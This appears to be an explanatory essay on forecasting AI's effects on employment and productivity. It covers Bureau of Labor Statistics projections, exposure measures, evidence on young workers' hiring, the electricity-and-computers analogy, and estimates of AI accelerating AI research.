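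All these figures assume that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau says its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. The Bureau also assumes full employment, so if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, its model would show more output and the same number of jobs. In effect, the model assumes that demand will grow enough to keep nearly everyone at work, the reverse of what Roessner assumed.

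AI will probably raise productivity more in some industries than in others, and the model could handle uneven gains. But the Bureau has no data showing which industries would gain most, and it considers any guess too speculative.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its projection for office jobs very little after a year of rapid progress in AI. Its previous projection was a fall of 3.9% from 2024 to 2034. It made a larger change to computer and mathematical jobs, cutting their projected growth from 10.1% to 7.3%.

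That previous set allows an early test because the Bureau listed 24 occupations it expected AI to affect. They included customer service representatives, whose jobs were projected to fall by 5.5%, and interpreters and translators, whose jobs were projected to rise by 1.7%. Together, the 24 were projected to lose about 99,000 of their 11.9 million jobs in ten years, or 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are rising with demand for health care, the projected loss is 1.2%.

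Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) tracked 18 occupations that the Bureau had flagged, which had about 10 million jobs in total. They lost 0.2% of those jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, the loss was 1.6%, according to the Daily Herald's reprint, *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. That one-year loss was larger than the loss the Bureau projected for the whole decade.

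The comparison is rough because the two lists differ, a single year can mislead, and companies were replacing customer service staff with websites and foreign call centres before chatbots could do the work. But the result fits the Bureau's long record of predicting the direction of change in detailed occupations while underestimating its size. If Heppner's factor of two to three applied to customer service representatives, the occupation would lose 11% to 17% of its jobs by 2034. But the factor does not apply automatically, because the Bureau has also overestimated the effect of automation on some occupations, such as hand packers.

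The Bureau of Labor Statistics defends its approach on the grounds that technology has usually changed occupations gradually. Michael Handel made this case in a 2022 Bureau article on the occupations that writers on automation most often cited as threatened. He compared their growth since 1999 with the projections to 2029 and found little sign that job losses were speeding up. He also found that the examples often included too many workers. Some writers counted three million drivers as vulnerable to self-driving lorries, but only 1.7 million drove heavy lorries, and some of those delivered cement or did other local work.

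Handel's data ended before ChatGPT appeared, so they don't cover the technology that now worries people most. His argument also has the same weakness as Hunt and Hunt's. Steady change in the past is good evidence that future change will be gradual as long as the new machines resemble the old ones, but the Bureau's critics dispute that they do.

### Measuring exposure

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne were among those critics, arguing that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology. In 2013 they published the best-known estimate of how AI and robots might affect work, which put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two.

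Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, two economists at the University of Melbourne, retraced how they reached that figure:

1. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts met in Oxford and looked through the descriptions of 70 occupations. They labelled 37 as fully automatable and 33 as not.
2. Frey and Osborne chose nine job characteristics that they thought made automation difficult, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model linking these to the 70 labels.
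3. They used the model to give all 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. They counted every worker in any occupation with a probability of at least 70%. Those workers held 47% of jobs.

The whole estimate therefore depends on 70 quick judgements. Coelli and Borland thought many of these were poor. For example, the experts labelled accountants and auditors as automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results. That objection is weaker now that language models can interpret accounts. Another objection, which has held up better, is that the experts had to assume all the necessary data would be available, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

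Coelli and Borland then compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with what happened to American occupations from 2013 to 2018. Because population and demand also affect employment, they tested only whether occupations with higher probabilities did worse than others, not whether job losses matched the predictions. The probabilities explained no more than sorting jobs into routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive already did, as economists had been doing since 2003.

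Atalay's finding that the same ratings improved on the Bureau's projections for 2010–20 seems to contradict this. But Atalay added the ratings to the Bureau's projections, while Coelli and Borland added them to a measure of routine work. The ratings may have improved the projections largely because they captured how routine each job was, which the Bureau had not fully taken into account. Neither test covers the full twenty years that Frey and Osborne allowed.

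Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs machines would actually replace. They were measuring technical potential, as Nora and Minc's 30% figure for French banks arguably did. But they also wrote that machines were likely to take over the high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and researchers applied their probabilities to dozens of other countries.

Later researchers mostly stopped asking whether a machine could take over a whole occupation and began to measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed. The IMF judged in 2024 that AI would help workers in many of those jobs instead of replacing them. In 2025 the International Labour Organization, a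 United Nations agency, counted 34% of jobs in high-income countries as exposed to generative AI. The 60% and 34% figures differ largely because the two organizations define exposure differently, and the gap is weak evidence about future employment.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combine five outside measures. Three estimate which tasks AI could help with. For two of these, researchers or language models judged whether AI could cut the time a task takes by at least half. The other two measures match records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to the tasks in each occupation. The Bureau ranks occupations on each measure, combines the ranks and sorts the occupations into four groups. According to TechInformed, the highest group contains 206 occupations, including web developers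 and customer service representatives.

The usage records improve on Frey and Osborne's workshop because they show what people already do with AI. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that an occupation's exposure category does not forecast job losses, wages or the spread of AI, and that the three theoretical measures are based on AI no better than it was in mid-2023. Because the categories come from ranking occupations against each other, they would stay the same if AI became twice as useful in every occupation. The Bureau also keeps the categories apart from its projections, so a student can look up an occupation's exposure but not how the Bureau expects that exposure to affect the number of jobs.

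### Young workers

Exposure measures have been most useful for studying changes that have already happened. Researchers use them to compare what has happened to more and less exposed jobs since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By the end of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of Denmark and the United States had found no effect on total employment, but effects had appeared in narrower groups. Writing jobs on one online freelance platform fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings there fell by 5.2%. Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

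The evidence was strongest for people starting their careers. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in the same occupations. In August 2025 they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to others. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), they estimated that employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

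In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France, the French central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It could not detect any fall in the total number of employees. Both findings are consistent with companies keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners.

Canadian evidence suggests that something other than AI caused the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy can produce that pattern because companies that stop expanding usually cut recruitment first, which affects young people most.

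Only the difference between jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that are not can count as evidence about AI, and even that difference may have other causes. Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, began to lay people off. Many of their programmers were in highly exposed occupations. Comparing workers of different ages within the same company partly solves this problem, because a company's troubles affect all its staff. But a company in trouble may lay off fewer of its experienced workers.

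These findings matter for how people use the Bureau's projections, which count all the jobs in an occupation. High school and college students are among the main readers of its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. If employers cut staff mostly by not replacing people who leave, an occupation's total can fall by only 4% in ten years while the number of openings for beginners falls much faster.

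## Whether computers are the right comparison for advanced AI

The Bureau's projections assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, which is reasonable only if AI resembles the machines that set that pace. Computers are the natural comparison because they also process information and people made so many checkable forecasts about them. How useful they are as a guide to advanced AI depends on why they changed the economy so slowly and whether the same causes are slowing AI.

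### Electric motors and the productivity paradox

In 1987 Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle economists call the productivity paradox. The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". Light bulbs were available by 1879, and power stations were running in New York and London by 1881. But an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Electric motors then drove less than 5% of American factory machinery, and they took about twenty more years to reach half.

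In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the shaft turned even when only one machine was in use. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shaft, so they gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on a single storey and arrange the machines in the order of the work, but this usually meant a new factory, and few owners would abandon an old one that still worked well. David attributed about half of the speed-up in American manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to these smaller motors.

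His paper implied that computers would pay off once companies had reorganised around them, but gave no date. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, and about 1.5% a year after that. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, quoted in *Computers, Growth, and Google*, calculated that information technology contributed at least as much to American growth over 25 years as electricity had over a comparable period.

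Two economists at the US Federal Reserve, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, had a simpler explanation for the delay. In the early 1990s computers made up only about 2% of American companies' equipment and buildings, too little to move national figures much. Companies are now spending enormous sums on AI, so if Oliner and Sichel were right, the gains could appear soon, but if David was right, they won't come until companies reorganise.

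### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply David's reasoning to AI. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so the label allows for enormous effects. They expect those effects to take decades, because people and institutions have to adapt at each stage between a new method and its widespread use. In slides of the same name, Narayanan illustrates the stages: language models are a new capability, an AI code editor is a product, individuals making simple apps are early adopters, and extreme personalisation of software would be a later adaptation.

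Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many people have tried AI but ask how much they use it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and managers there have good reasons to wait. A reviewer on Jotwell, where law professors review recent scholarship, notes that this argument for patience does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

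The productivity figures fit this view so far. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth was faster than the average for 2005 to 2019, slower than during the computer boom, and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

The same figures would also fit a world in which AI is about to cause enormous change, because productivity statistics can confirm a large change after it has happened but give little warning of one. ChatGPT had been available for less than four years, and evidence from the first four years of electric power stations would not have shown how electricity would affect the economy in the 1920s.

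### What computers left to people

The main argument against the comparison is that computers needed step-by-step instructions, so they took over routine tasks and left judgement to people. Companies therefore had to redesign jobs around the machine, which took time. Current AI systems learn from examples and can follow a request in ordinary language, so a company may have less to redesign.

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that computers are no longer limited to tasks whose steps people can write down, since nobody could have written down the steps for proving a theorem that no one knew how to prove. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y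 sus fronteras reported that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model had found the argument and that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected that there would be few real-world mental tasks in which machines far surpass people, as they do in chess. They predicted that trained people would keep up in political forecasting and persuasion. Their expectation has failed in mathematics, but mathematics is unusually like chess because luck plays no part and a computer can check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues found that AI did much worse when it had to use judgement. AI's performance may be coming to depend less on whether work is routine than on whether it is easy to check.

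Much ordinary office work is still beyond AI. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, to find out whether they could replace its staff. Its answer in October 2026 was "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

AI has also spread faster than computers did, partly because people could use it on phones and computers they already had. More than a billion people use AI four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas American households took 19 years from the launch of IBM's Personal Computer to reach 50% computer ownership. Revenue is a better measure than the number of users of how much people value AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025,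 and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate partway through 2026.

Mathematicians adopted AI especially quickly. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November 2026. A mathematician can start using AI without asking a regulator, a hospital board or an insurer. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions determine how quickly AI spreads, but it also means AI can spread in a few years where institutions have little control.

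The essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the view that AI is normal technology is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether hospitals will take decades to adopt AI.

### AI that helps to build AI

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with computers is that AI may speed up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a July 2025 workshop there, describes how some observers see AI's growing role in AI research as a sign of rapid acceleration to come, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

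Computers have long helped to build computers, and engineers could not design a modern chip without software. Yet for decades, better tools and a growing workforce kept chips improving at a fairly steady rate rather than an explosive one, because each improvement was harder to find than the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

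Google reported something similar in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and said people were still involved while AI automated some parts of the work. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google credited the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

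On 29 November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for any AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do a large share of the work while progress continues at the old rate, as happened in chip design. But Google had an incentive not to find rapid acceleration, since its finding appeared in a safety report, where acceleration would have been a reason for stricter safeguards. An executive competing for customers has an incentive to talk about momentum. The safety report's claim deserves more weight because Google compared it with a measured trend.

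The main evidence on the other side is METR's November estimate for Anthropic, about twice the historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Their estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. When they included other companies' models, the estimate was 1.4 times, which suggests that Anthropic may be accelerating more than its competitors.

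According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic invited METR's researchers in as it prepared to sell shares to the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time companies began building models that reason at length before they answer. But METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the earlier acceleration does not explain the newer one.

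In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capability depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply the whole speed-up. To double overall progress, methods would have to improve about three times as fast if they had supplied half of earlier progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds.
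2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. Tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour, since the square root of nine is three. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she puts the increase in labour at four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about ten times.

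Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Such self-reports can be badly wrong. In METR's own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, though with much weaker tools. Cotra's figure also depends on her second step. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, her range of four to nine would fall to about three to five.

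Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolates from about one year of unusual growth at one company. Underestimating the acceleration is just as possible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

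Direct tests of whether AI can do research alone have had less dramatic results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. This does not contradict METR's findings, because AI that cannot run a research project alone can still save researchers a great deal of time.

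### Which past cases to count

A forecaster can estimate how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened. The set of past cases is called the reference class. Any event belongs to many reference classes, and the estimate depends on which one the forecaster chooses.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to replace the researchers at an AI company by the end of 2030. One reference class for this forecast is old predictions that machines would take over skilled mental work by a certain date. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work, Good that they could take over the hardest scientific problems, and Roessner that they would write software automatically. None of the three came true on time. A standard rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a chance of 1 in 5, or 20%, so 50% looks reckless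 against that class.

Another reference class is the four AI questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament. In each, AI reached a level that most participants had thought unlikely by that date. The same rule applied to these four questions gives 5 in 6, or 83%, which makes 50% look cautious.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class that still has reliable statistics. The old forecasts were about whole jobs but entirely different machines. The tournament questions were about today's kind of AI, but three of the four were about scores on fixed tests. The class that matches on both counts, replacing whole research teams with modern AI, has no past cases, so Reichenbach's advice doesn't settle which class to use. Giving the two available classes equal weight produces an average of about 52%, but nothing in the data justifies equal weights.

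Arguments about causes can help decide how much weight the computer record deserves in each forecast. It deserves a lot in a forecast about hospitals, because doctors, insurers and regulators still decide what hospitals use. It deserves less in a forecast about research inside an AI company, which can adopt its own tools as soon as they work.

### Lessons that need the comparison, and lessons that don't

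The distinction between capability and diffusion applies whichever past cases a forecaster compares AI with. Even if Cotra is right about research, a model that exists only inside one company has not yet changed a clinic or a school. Hunt and Hunt's objection to the fixed-demand assumption also applies, since customers respond to a lower price whatever kind of machine made it possible. Asking what an organisation gains from using a technology, or from describing it in a certain way, remains useful too, as with Google's two statements.

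The expectation that new jobs will replace old ones has a strong record, but whether it holds for AI depends on how well the comparison with computers fits. The 1966 automation commission rightly rejected the idea that paid work would become obsolete, and David Autor and his colleagues have estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. People got those jobs, however, because machines could not do the new work. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, the task may not create a job.

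Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more time specifying, supervising and checking what AI does. Google's figure of 88% suggests programmers already work this way. That would change if companies came to trust AI to check itself. People might still find work, because computing power is limited and companies would use it where it was worth most. But their wages could fall below what they need to live on, as Leontief feared when he compared workers to horses.

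The advice that people have time to adjust also depends on the comparison with computers. Office clerks had that time in the 1980s because companies took decades to reorganise around computers. Giving a 40-year-old programmer the same advice today assumes that companies will reorganise around AI just as slowly.
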